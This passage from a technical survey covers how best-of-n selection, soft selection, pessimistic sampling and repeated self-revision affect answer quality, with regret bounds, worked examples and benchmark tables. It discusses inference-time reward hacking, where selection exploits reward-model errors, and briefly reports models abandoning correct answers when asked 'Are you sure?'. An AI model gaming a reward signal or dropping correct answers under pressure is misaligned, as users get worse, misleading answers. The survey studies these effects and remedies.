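Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √(C × ε²), so the algorithm matches the general limit up to a constant. In the example with C = 2 and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.007 and each term is about 0.014. The bound does not depend on the number of draws, n, but actual quality can still decline with more draws if it starts above the level the bound guarantees.

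Matching the limit takes more computation. In the same example, the theorem requires roughly 1,350 draws, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 150 to optimize the best-of-n bound. Some of this extra computation is unavoidable, because Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the limit with far fewer than 1/ε draws. Developers also still have to tune β, since its best value depends on C and ε. Best-of-n, however, can miss the limit even when C and ε are known.

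### What happened in experiments

Huang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on three sets of questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used small base models, including Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models with about 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly sampled from this pool.

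The main tables compare best-of-n at n = 8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at its best β. The numbers below are relative changes in accuracy compared with a single answer from the base model. OASST is the smallest of the reward models and ArmoRM is the largest.

| Base model and task | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
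| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | ArmoRM | +102.1% | +91.4% |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in 28 of the 44 combinations in these tables and best-of-n in 15, with one tie, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. The reward model made a large difference. With OASST, InferenceTimePessimism never did worse than best-of-n, but with ArmoRM, best-of-n did better in seven of 11 combinations. On one GSM8K problem the researchers examined closely, ArmoRM scored the best correct answer above every incorrect one, so a large n could only help.

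The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers tuned β but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well once n is tuned too. This fits their theory, since all three tasks have right or wrong answers and the two coverage coefficients are equal. They also tested open-ended questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but 128 questions and five repetitions were too few to tell the algorithms apart. The experiments confirm that too large an n can hurt performance, but not that InferenceTimePessimism beats tuned best-of-n where the theory predicts it should.

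### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n, with its temperature τ, is a simpler way to rely less on the top score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its regret against a comparator that always returns an answer with the highest true reward. They measure the reward model's error by

τ × ln( average under p of e^((score − true reward)² / τ) )

At high temperatures, this measure is close to the mean squared error. As τ approaches zero, selection follows the scores more closely and rare errors count for more, so the measure approaches the largest squared error on any answer. In the earlier example, where 1% of answers had scores that were 0.1 too high, the measure is about 0.0001 at high temperatures and 0.0054 at τ = 0.001.

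The paper identifies conditions under which soft best-of-n has a smaller upper bound on regret than ordinary best-of-n. In the conference version, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) report that softening reduces overoptimisation in theory and in experiments, especially when the reward model is poor. A smaller upper bound does not prove that the regret itself is smaller, so the experiments are important evidence.

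Soft selection is still not optimal in the framework of Huang and colleagues. With many draws it approaches the KL-regularised optimum, which they note can fall short of the general limit at every temperature. Soft selection's weights grow exponentially with the score, while those of InferenceTimePessimism grow only linearly, so soft selection can give far more probability to a rare answer with an inflated score.

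### Counting wrong comparisons

Sriraman and Block object to squared error because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but it can greatly increase the squared error. They propose the pairwise error, ε_pw, instead. This is the probability that the score and the true reward rank two answers drawn from the base model differently, where a tie in the score or the reward, but not both, counts as half an error.

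A small pairwise error does not guarantee a small squared error, or vice versa. If every score is ten times the true reward, the pairwise error is zero but the squared error is large. If one answer in ten is excellent and the rest are nearly equal to each other in quality, tiny scoring errors can scramble the order of the rest. The pairwise error can then stay above 20% while the squared error approaches zero.

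They measure performance by win rate against the base model, judged by the true reward, and regret is the comparator's win rate minus the algorithm's. In place of C they use the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the base model's:

E_M = sum over all answers y of max(0, g(y) − M × p(y))

It is zero if no answer is more than M times as likely under the comparator, and it is never more than C/M. Their bound for best-of-n is, up to a constant,

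regret ≤ n × ε_pw × ln(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = n / ln(1/ε_pw)

Here too, one term falls as n increases and another grows with the errors. The error term is also proportional to n, because best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, and so makes wrong comparisons at most n times as common.

Sriraman and Block then prove that for any algorithm there are cases in which the regret is at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M × ε_pw + E_M. Tuned best-of-n matches this up to a logarithmic factor, so no algorithm can have a substantially better guarantee. The proof assumes that each individual answer has probability zero, so it fits long answers better than short ones.

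The choice of n still matters. Suppose C = 2 and the reward model misorders one pair in 5,000. If we replace E_M with C/M and ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.04 at n = 100 but 0.20 at both n = 10 and n = 1,000. Real reward models probably make far more mistakes. If one pair in ten is misordered, the error term reaches 1 by n = 10, and the bound is uninformative. The bound can therefore explain why best-of-64 worked in WebGPT only if WebGPT's reward model misordered fewer than about one pair in 64.

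To prevent extra draws from doing harm, Sriraman and Block propose a variant. Draw n answers, keep the n/M with the highest scores (rounding up), and return one of them at random. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, the algorithm picks at random from the top 100. Its regret is at most a constant times

E_M + M × ε_pw + 1/n

so more draws only improve the guarantee. The output is close to that of rewind-and-repeat with a threshold that one answer in M reaches, but the algorithm estimates the threshold from its own draws. Developers still have to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n is not a concern.

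They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than this variant on win rate. Their proof uses a base model with three possible answers, for example with these values:

| Answer | Base probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Misleading | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

The comparator always gives the excellent answer. With M = 10 and many draws, the variant returns the excellent answer 99% of the time and the misleading one 1% of the time, so its regret is about one percentage point. Even with the best β, InferenceTimePessimism's target distribution gives the misleading answer a probability of 9%, because its weights grow with the score. Its regret is 8.7 points. Ordinary best-of-n has a regret of 4.5 points at its best n, which is about 38. Other choices of the numbers can make the ratio of InferenceTimePessimism's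 regret to the variant's arbitrarily large.

### Why the two results do not contradict each other

The three-answer example is consistent with the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism. The scores put 99.8% of pairs in the right order, but their root-mean-square error is 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee depends on the squared error, which is so large here that the guarantee doesn't exclude any outcome.

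The results also depend on the performance measure. According to Sriraman and Block, the cases that make best-of-n suboptimal depend on rare answers with a very high true reward. Missing these answers lowers the average reward substantially but hardly changes the win rate. They also show that if true rewards have no upper limit, the regret in average reward can be arbitrarily large even as the pairwise error approaches zero.

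The choice between the theories therefore depends on the application. If a few very good or very bad answers matter more than many small differences, average true reward is the better measure, and a developer needs evidence that the scores are accurate in size as well as in order. If people will only compare answers with each other, the scores only need to rank them correctly. When answers are simply right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, since a ten-point increase in the percentage of correct answers raises the win rate against the base model by exactly five points. Both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal in this case.

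## Why can drawing more samples make the chosen answer worse?

To explain why drawing more samples can lower quality, we have to look at which answers get the highest scores and how good those answers are. The regret bounds in the previous section are not enough, because their error term can grow without quality falling.

### The rise and fall in experiments

Tracking the true reward at large n would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then ran best-of-n using a small model's scores and measured the gold score of each selected answer.

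The average gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fits the results:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α is the initial slope and β describes how fast the benefit wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the gain takes far more samples to fall back to zero than to reach its peak. If the gain peaked at 4 nats (n of about 150), it would return to zero at 16 nats (n of about 24 million).

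Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Base model size mattered less, as models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

The curve is an average over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned one about potholes, which scored 0.55. The gold model only approximates human judgment, and people would presumably prefer "A sponge" to the other two answers.

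*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how the height of the peak depends on training data. In its simplified theory, M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. If true rewards follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, no method can gain more than σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM)). With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises this limit by only about a quarter.

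In their experiments, the peak gold score was close to a straight-line function of √(ln M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), but ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the ten settings. The results therefore show that the peak grows very slowly with more data, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. The theory also puts an upper limit on the gain but does not derive the fall in gold score after the peak.

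### Why random errors are not enough

When scores are noisy, picking the highest of many tends to favor answers whose scores are too high. This is the winner's curse, as in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. It explains why the selected answer is worse than its score suggests, but not why it gets worse as n grows.

Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both the reward and the error are Gaussian. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises in proportion to the score. The proportion is the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score, so if the reward and the error have equal variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in expected true reward. Drawing more samples therefore raises the expected true reward by less than it raises the score, but never lowers it.

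Drawing more samples can make the chosen answer worse only if the reward model's scores are less reliable for the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that best-of-n increasingly selects answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. They interpret β as the size of this effect but did not test that interpretation separately.

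The outcome also depends on how quickly high scores become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a Gaussian, the probability of a value above s falls at least exponentially as s grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls much more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/s². If the errors have heavy tails and the true reward does not, the highest scores come mostly from large errors.

### A contest between correct and incorrect answers

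*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) derives how drawing more samples can make the chosen answer worse on problems with right and wrong answers. If the base model is right with probability p, then n draws contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one.

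With two draws, the scores affect accuracy only if exactly one answer is correct. Let p be the probability that a single draw is correct, and a the probability that the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one. Compared with a single draw, accuracy changes by p × (1 − p) × (2a − 1), so the second draw helps if a is more than one half. For Gaussian scores, this requires correct answers to have a higher average score than incorrect ones. As the number of draws grows, the averages matter less because the top scores come only from the upper tails.

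Yano and colleagues compare the tails using extreme value theory, which describes how the highest of many draws is distributed. For most common distributions, after shifting and rescaling, this distribution approaches one of three shapes. The first covers light tails, where the maximum grows slowly. For Gaussian scores, going from 100 to 10,000 draws raises it by about 1.3 standard deviations. The second covers heavy tails, where the maximum grows much faster. With the 1/s² tail, the same increase in draws makes the top score about ten times as large. The third covers scores with an upper limit, which the top score gradually approaches.

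We can therefore use the approximations to see which group's top score becomes higher as n grows. Combined with the effect of the second draw, this comparison gives four patterns.

| Effect of the second draw | Group with the higher top scores at large n | Typical accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Hurts | Correct | Falls, then recovers |
| Helps | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards zero |
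| Hurts | Incorrect | Falls towards zero |

The third row describes overoptimisation. In a borderline case, neither group comes to dominate and accuracy settles at an intermediate value. For Gaussian scores, this requires the two groups to have identical distributions, so it should be rare.

### A worked Gaussian example

Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. If the base model is right half the time, an answer that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 37% at a score of 4 and 12% at a score of 5. Drawing more samples tends to raise the highest score, eventually into the range where most answers are wrong.

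For a rough estimate of when this happens, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the highest of n Gaussian scores is about μ + σ × √(2 × ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Setting the values for correct answers (c) and incorrect answers (w) equal gives the crossover:

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²) )

In the example, n* is e², or about 7. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers were 1.2 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 270,000. A modest change in the spread of the scores can therefore determine whether the crossover occurs at a realistic number of samples.

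The crossover and the best n are different. The table gives the actual accuracy in both cases, again for a base model that is right half the time.

| n | Standard deviation of 1.5 | Standard deviation of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 74% |
| 128 | 43% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 72% |

With the larger standard deviation, accuracy peaks at about 65% when n = 5, close to the crossover. With the smaller standard deviation, accuracy peaks near n = 100 and is still about 62% at the crossover, where n = 270,000.

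Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order estimate, meaning it keeps only the largest term. It leaves out p, which determines how many answers each group has. It also overstates the top scores, since the highest of seven Gaussian draws averages 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, while the formula gives 1.97. Most importantly, accuracy starts to fall when the lead of the correct answers begins to shrink, which can be long before the lead disappears. The crossover agreed well with the best n in the paper's simulations, but the example above shows that this does not hold in general.

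### Slow improvement with an imperfect selector

Even when correct answers win in the long run, an imperfect reward model can make progress very slow. A perfect selector fails only if all n answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, every 22 extra draws cut the failure rate to a tenth. (This is for one problem. Averaged over problems of very different difficulty, even perfect selection can improve as slowly as a power of n.)

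With an imperfect selector, each extra draw may also add an incorrect answer with a high score. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both Gaussian, with standard deviations σ_c and σ_i, and the ratio r = σ_c/σ_i is above 1. After n draws, the top correct score is roughly σ_c × √(2 × ln n). Each incorrect answer exceeds that score with a probability of about n^(−r²). There are roughly n incorrect answers, so the failure rate falls approximately as n^(1−r²), apart from factors that change more slowly.

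For r = 1.2, the failure rate is proportional to n^(−0.44), so cutting it to a tenth takes nearly 190 times as many draws. If the two standard deviations are equal and correct answers only have a higher average, the failure rate falls more slowly than any power of n. Yano and colleagues first use the extreme-value approximation to derive a slightly different exponent, −2(r − 1). They correct it in an appendix, because the maximum of Gaussian draws approaches its limiting distribution very slowly.

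### What real scores look like

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on a public dataset of mathematics and programming problems, which has 10,000 answers per problem and covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and a base model. They scored the answers with six reward models and summarised the scores for three combinations of dataset and base model, giving 18 cases. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. When they examined problems individually, about 71% met both Gaussian conditions for eventual overoptimisation.

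However, in the full results for four of the reward models, average accuracy rose at every step from n = 32 to n = 8,192. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for example, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5%. Accuracy declined only within the subset of problems that showed overoptimisation, where it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% with the same reward model. This fits Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that best-of-8,192 still did very well with their strongest reward model.

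Several factors may explain why average accuracy kept rising even though 71% of problems met the conditions. The crossover may lie beyond 8,192 samples on many of those problems, and gains on other problems can outweigh the losses. A larger variance also doesn't always mean a longer upper tail. On the GSM8K word problems, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail with all six reward models, so much of their larger variance may have come from very low-scoring answers, which are never chosen. The scores also often fit a Gaussian poorly. On one set of mathematics problems, the scores of incorrect answers passed a standard normality test on 45% of problems with one reward model, but on only 5% with another.

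The same paper proposes a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 draws, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the higher-scoring one as the correct group. Sampling stops if the lower-scoring curve is wider and n has passed the estimated crossover. With a limit of 8,192 draws, the rule reduced the number of draws by 21% to 32% with these four reward models and changed overall accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points. On the problems with overoptimisation, it helped only partly, raising final accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6% with the Skywork model above. We would expect this if the crossover often comes well after the best n.

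### Four remedies and what they assume about the tail

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, which chooses n using a set of answers whose scores and true rewards are known. HedgeTune can also tune the temperature of soft best-of-n, or the average number of samples in Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of samples. For uniformly distributed scores, Best-of-Poisson stays within 0.007 nats of the KL-regularised optimum with the same average score.

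The method works with ranks, so it doesn't need the score distribution to have a particular shape. But it relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state this theorem for all bounded true rewards, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, suppose an answer is correct only if its rank is between 0.9 and 0.999 or above 0.99999. Accuracy is then 10% at n = 1, 95% at n = 50, 10% again at n = 10,000 and almost 100% at n = 1,000,000. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the rank rises. In practice, the method also needs enough labelled answers from the very top of the ranking, where they are rarest.

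Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, measure the tail separately for each prompt using the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from the ratios between the largest values. Their method follows the scores closely when the tail is light and less closely when it is heavy. They report that this adaptive rule beats fixed rules, including best-of-n, on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference evaluations.

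The method assumes that a heavy tail is a sign that high scores are unreliable. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if the tail comes from correct answers. A tail estimate based on all the scores together cannot show whether the tail comes from correct or incorrect answers.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, assume instead that high scores are unreliable when the answer is unusual. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so their method, caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the score. Unlike InferenceTimePessimism, which restricts the whole output distribution, caution penalises individual answers.

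They tested it with a small Llama model and the OASST reward model. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512. BBH-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Score and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

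The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BBH-Hard, although the researchers had trained the network only on GSM8K problems. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model's score worked best, which suggests that the reward model was of little use there and that the most ordinary answer was more likely to be right. On tasks where the best answers are unusual, the penalty could remove them.

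*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) changes the tail by combining several models. Its method, the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), scores each answer with a weighted sum of reward-model scores and language-model log-probabilities. The weights come from a small set of prompts with known true rewards, and a model that tends to score bad answers above good ones can get a negative weight.

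Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with yes-or-no questions and models whose evidence for the right answer follows a joint Gaussian. If each model alone is right 84% of the time, combining four models with independent errors gives the right answer 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach 90%, and no number of models can exceed about 92%. An incorrect answer that one reward model scores too highly will still win if the others also score it too highly, which may well happen when developers train them on similar data.

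## What does repeated revision do to the quality of an answer?

We can model iterative refinement as a sequence of answers, each revised from the one before. If every answer is either right or wrong, the accuracy of the final answer depends on how often revision corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right one wrong.

### The accuracy recursion

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, turn this idea into a formula. Let k be the probability that a correct answer is still correct after a round (k for keep), and f the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct (f for fix). If a share A of the answers is correct now, the share after one more round is

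new A = A × k + (1 − A) × f

The round spoils a share A × (1 − k) of the answers and fixes a share (1 − A) × f. Accuracy stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at the limit

L = f / (1 − k + f)

Subtracting L from both sides of the recursion shows that each round multiplies the distance from the limit by k − f. After t rounds, accuracy is therefore

A_t = L + (k − f)^t × (A_0 − L)

The table works this out for two pairs of probabilities.

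| Rounds | k = 0.95, f = 0.20, start at 60% | k = 0.95, f = 0.20, start at 90% | k = 0.85, f = 0.10, start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% | 44.7% |
| Limit | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Repeated revision moves accuracy toward a limit. If that limit is between 60% and 90%, the same revision process improves a model that starts at 60% and harms one that starts at 90%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, but this is true only when accuracy starts below it.

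Revision is especially risky for a model that is already accurate, because most of the answers it revises are already right. If a model is right 93% of the time and revision fixes one in five of its errors, its accuracy rises only if revision makes fewer than about 1.5% of its correct answers wrong. In *Self-Refine*, GPT-4 started at almost this accuracy on the mathematics problems and barely improved.

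The difference k − f measures how much the old answer influences the new one. If the model ignored its old answer, k and f would be equal and accuracy would reach the limit in one round. A perfect verifier that stops the process at the first correct answer makes k equal to 1, so the limit is 100% as long as f is above zero.

### How well the recursion predicts accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the formula with eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets that cover mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. They ran only some of the 64 pairings of model and dataset, including all eight models on a set of yes-or-no questions. In each run, they asked the question again for five rounds and showed the model only its latest answer. They estimated k and f from a single round and used them to predict the rest of the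 curve.

The predicted and measured curves were close together. Their agreement in the first round is weak evidence for the formula, because accurate estimates of k and f guarantee it. The later rounds test whether k and f stay constant, and both were nearly constant with Llama3-8B.

In a more demanding test, the researchers chose the initial answers so that Llama3-8B's starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy approached the same final value each time. When they replaced the neutral prompt with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, accuracy fell towards a lower final value, which fits earlier findings that this question makes models abandon correct answers.

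The recursion takes k and f as measured inputs, so it predicts a curve but doesn't explain why a model fixes one error in five rather than one in ten. Explaining that rate requires a theory of where the improvement in a revised answer comes from.

### Where the recursion can break

The formula uses the same k and f for every question, but these probabilities can differ between questions. Suppose half the questions start at 50% accuracy and have k = 1 and f = 0.8, while the other half start at 90% and have k = 0.9 and f = 0. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to about 86% in the first round. With the average k and f from that round, the formula gives 91% after five rounds, but accuracy actually falls to 77%, because the first group has almost nothing left to gain while the second keeps losing correct answers.

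Results from *RefineBench* show a milder version of this problem. In one setting, the researchers told the model after each turn which items on a grading checklist its answer had failed. Over four revisions, GPT-5's share of answers that met every item rose from 27.5% to 64.8%, 73.9%, 76.9% and 79.0%. The first revision repaired a net 51% of the failed answers, the second 26% of those that remained, the third 11% and the fourth 9%. The repair rate probably fell because the model fixed the easier failures first.

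Behaviour can also change from round to round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer, but *Self-Refine* keeps all earlier answers and feedback in the prompt, so a later round may not work like the first. *RefineBench* tracked how often the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept or lost correct work when it revised without feedback. From its figures, k works out to 94% and f to 3% in the first revision, but 57% and 14% in the second. Using the first pair for both revisions predicts that 43% would be correct after the second, but the measured share was 33%. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer and checked its work much less, which may be why the probabilities shifted.

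A third difficulty is that many answers are neither right nor wrong. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, extend the analysis to answers with many degrees of quality. They assume that training has brought the model exactly to the KL-regularised optimum, and that the reward for turning one answer into another is the difference in their quality. They also assume that before training, the model was as likely to turn answer A into answer B as the reverse, after allowing for how common each is in the data.

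Under these assumptions, every answer has a number V, its potential, such that

P(A becomes B) / P(B becomes A) = e^(V(A) − V(B))

This property, called detailed balance, means that the process has a limiting distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to e^(−V). Tan and Hong prove that another round never increases the KL divergence from this distribution. They also bound the number of rounds needed to reach a good answer. If each round lowers V by at least γ on average until V falls below some target, the expected number of rounds is at most the gap between the starting V and the lowest possible V, divided by γ. If the gap is 5 and γ is 0.5, the bound is ten rounds.

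The accuracy recursion is the simplest case, with only two states, right and wrong. In the general case, answers that start out better than the limit can also get worse as they approach it. The potential V depends on more than quality, since it is lower for answers that are common in the data. The limit may therefore favour an ordinary answer over a better but unusual one.

Tan and Hong cite an earlier study that observed detailed balance in practice, but their assumptions are strong. These assumptions rule out cycles, such as one in which a model tends to make a short email more detailed, a detailed one friendlier, and a friendly one shorter again.

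### Three ways to choose the final answer

So far we have assumed that the procedure returns its last answer. It could instead return the highest-scoring answer it has produced. The returned answer's score then cannot fall with further revision, although its true reward still can, as in best-of-n.

The choice of which answer to return makes a large difference if the scores are good. In the harmful case in the table, with k = 0.85, f = 0.10 and a starting accuracy of 60%, the last answer is correct 45% of the time after five rounds. A perfect reward model picking from the same six answers would find a correct one whenever there is one, which happens 76% of the time.

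The third option is to use the Metropolis-Hastings rule from statistics to decide whether to accept each revision. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, apply this rule to language models in a method called QAlign. Each round has three steps.

1. Pick a random position in the current answer.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new answer with probability min(1, e^((new score − old score)/τ) × old length / new length). Otherwise keep the old one.

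Suppose the current email scores 1.3, the new one scores 0.9, both have the same length, and τ is 0.5. The procedure accepts the worse email 45% of the time. If the scores were swapped, it would always accept the new email. Sometimes accepting a worse answer lets the procedure move away from an answer it can't improve in small steps.

With enough rounds, the distribution of the current answer approaches the KL-regularised optimum, p(y) × e^(score/τ) / Z. The acceptance rule depends on the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's under this optimum, so the constant Z cancels. The two answers share their opening, so their base probabilities differ only in the endings, and this factor also cancels because the base model proposes each ending with exactly that probability. This leaves the score difference and a correction for length, since a longer answer has more positions to pick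 from. Accepting revisions according to these two quantities gives detailed balance, with the optimum as the limiting distribution.

Faria and Smith point out that best-of-n, unlike QAlign, has no fixed target. If scores are roughly Gaussian, best-of-n behaves approximately like the optimum at a temperature that falls as n grows. By their formula, the temperature is about 0.42 standard deviations of the score at n = 100 and 0.27 at n = 10,000. Drawing more samples therefore makes selection stronger, while running more rounds of QAlign only brings the output closer to a target the developer has already chosen.

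In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, QAlign raised accuracy on GSM8K by 35% relative to a single answer. Unlike best-of-n, it did not get worse with more computation. Part of the gain may come from voting, however, because QAlign takes a majority vote over the whole sequence of answers rather than returning the last one. For open-ended tasks, it picks the answer most similar to the others.

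Revision towards a fixed target distribution can still make answers worse. In the earlier three-answer example, a rare, misleading answer gets the highest score, and with τ = 0.1 the KL-regularised optimum gives it a probability of 95%. Metropolis-Hastings revision would slowly approach that distribution, and the average true reward would drop from 0.55 to 0.03.

### Revision without a reward model

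*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the same kind of rule without a reward model. Its target distribution gives each answer y a probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability for that answer and α is above 1. If α = 2, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely.

Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers differs from the usual way to make a model more predictable, which is to sharpen the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose 40% of answers start with token A and all continue identically, while 60% start with B and split evenly among three continuations. (This adapts an example from the paper.) Sharpening the first token with α = 2 lowers the probability of A to 31%, because B is the more likely token. Sharpening whole answers raises it to 57%, because the most likely answer starts with A. Karan and Du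 argue that this helps with reasoning, where a likely early step can lead only to unlikely solutions.

They report that, with small models from 2024, their method nearly matched a standard form of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and beat it on programming problems. The method requires the base model's likely answers to be good ones, which may not be true on other tasks.

We also can't infer much from a known limit about how long the process takes to reach it. Karan and Du warn that the number of rounds can grow exponentially, particularly for long answers. To reduce this problem, they build the answer in blocks and revise the text so far several times before adding the next block. A follow-up, *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), also describes sampling from this target as hard.

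Neither method uses written feedback. For ordinary iterative refinement, the acceptance rule would need the probability that the model turns the old answer into the new one and the probability of the reverse. Faria and Smith note that this would make the rule more complicated than theirs. The known limiting distribution therefore does not apply to procedures like *Self-Refine*.

### Revision with and without guidance

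*RefineBench* tested how well 34 models, the newest from 2025, revise their answers. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer met them. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every criterion at the initial answer and at turn five, after up to four revisions.

| Model | Initial answer | Revised alone | Revised with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
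| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Unguided revision changed average scores by −2.5 to +2.6 points across all 34 models. Some effects in individual subjects were larger. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions. Models could decide when to stop, and most stopped around the third or fourth turn, although few of their answers met all the criteria.

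The guided results show that models can make requested changes. But these results exaggerate how much better the answers would seem to an independent judge, because the feedback listed the same criteria that the judge then checked. In a variant with less help, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the complete checklist but had to work out what to change, and it reached 75.8%. When models received feedback on only half of the criteria, they fixed those items well but still struggled with the rest.

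### Convergence and improvement

Text that stops changing has converged, but it may not have improved. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, a much newer model than most of those above, to revise 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times each. They measured how much each revision changed the text using edit distance, the number of character changes divided by the length of the longer version.

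At temperature 0, which is meant to make the model always pick the most likely token, the average edit fell from 5.9% of the text in the first round to 0.03% in the tenth. Every abstract reached a round that changed nothing, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, the average edit shrank by about 60% per round towards a floor of 0.7%.

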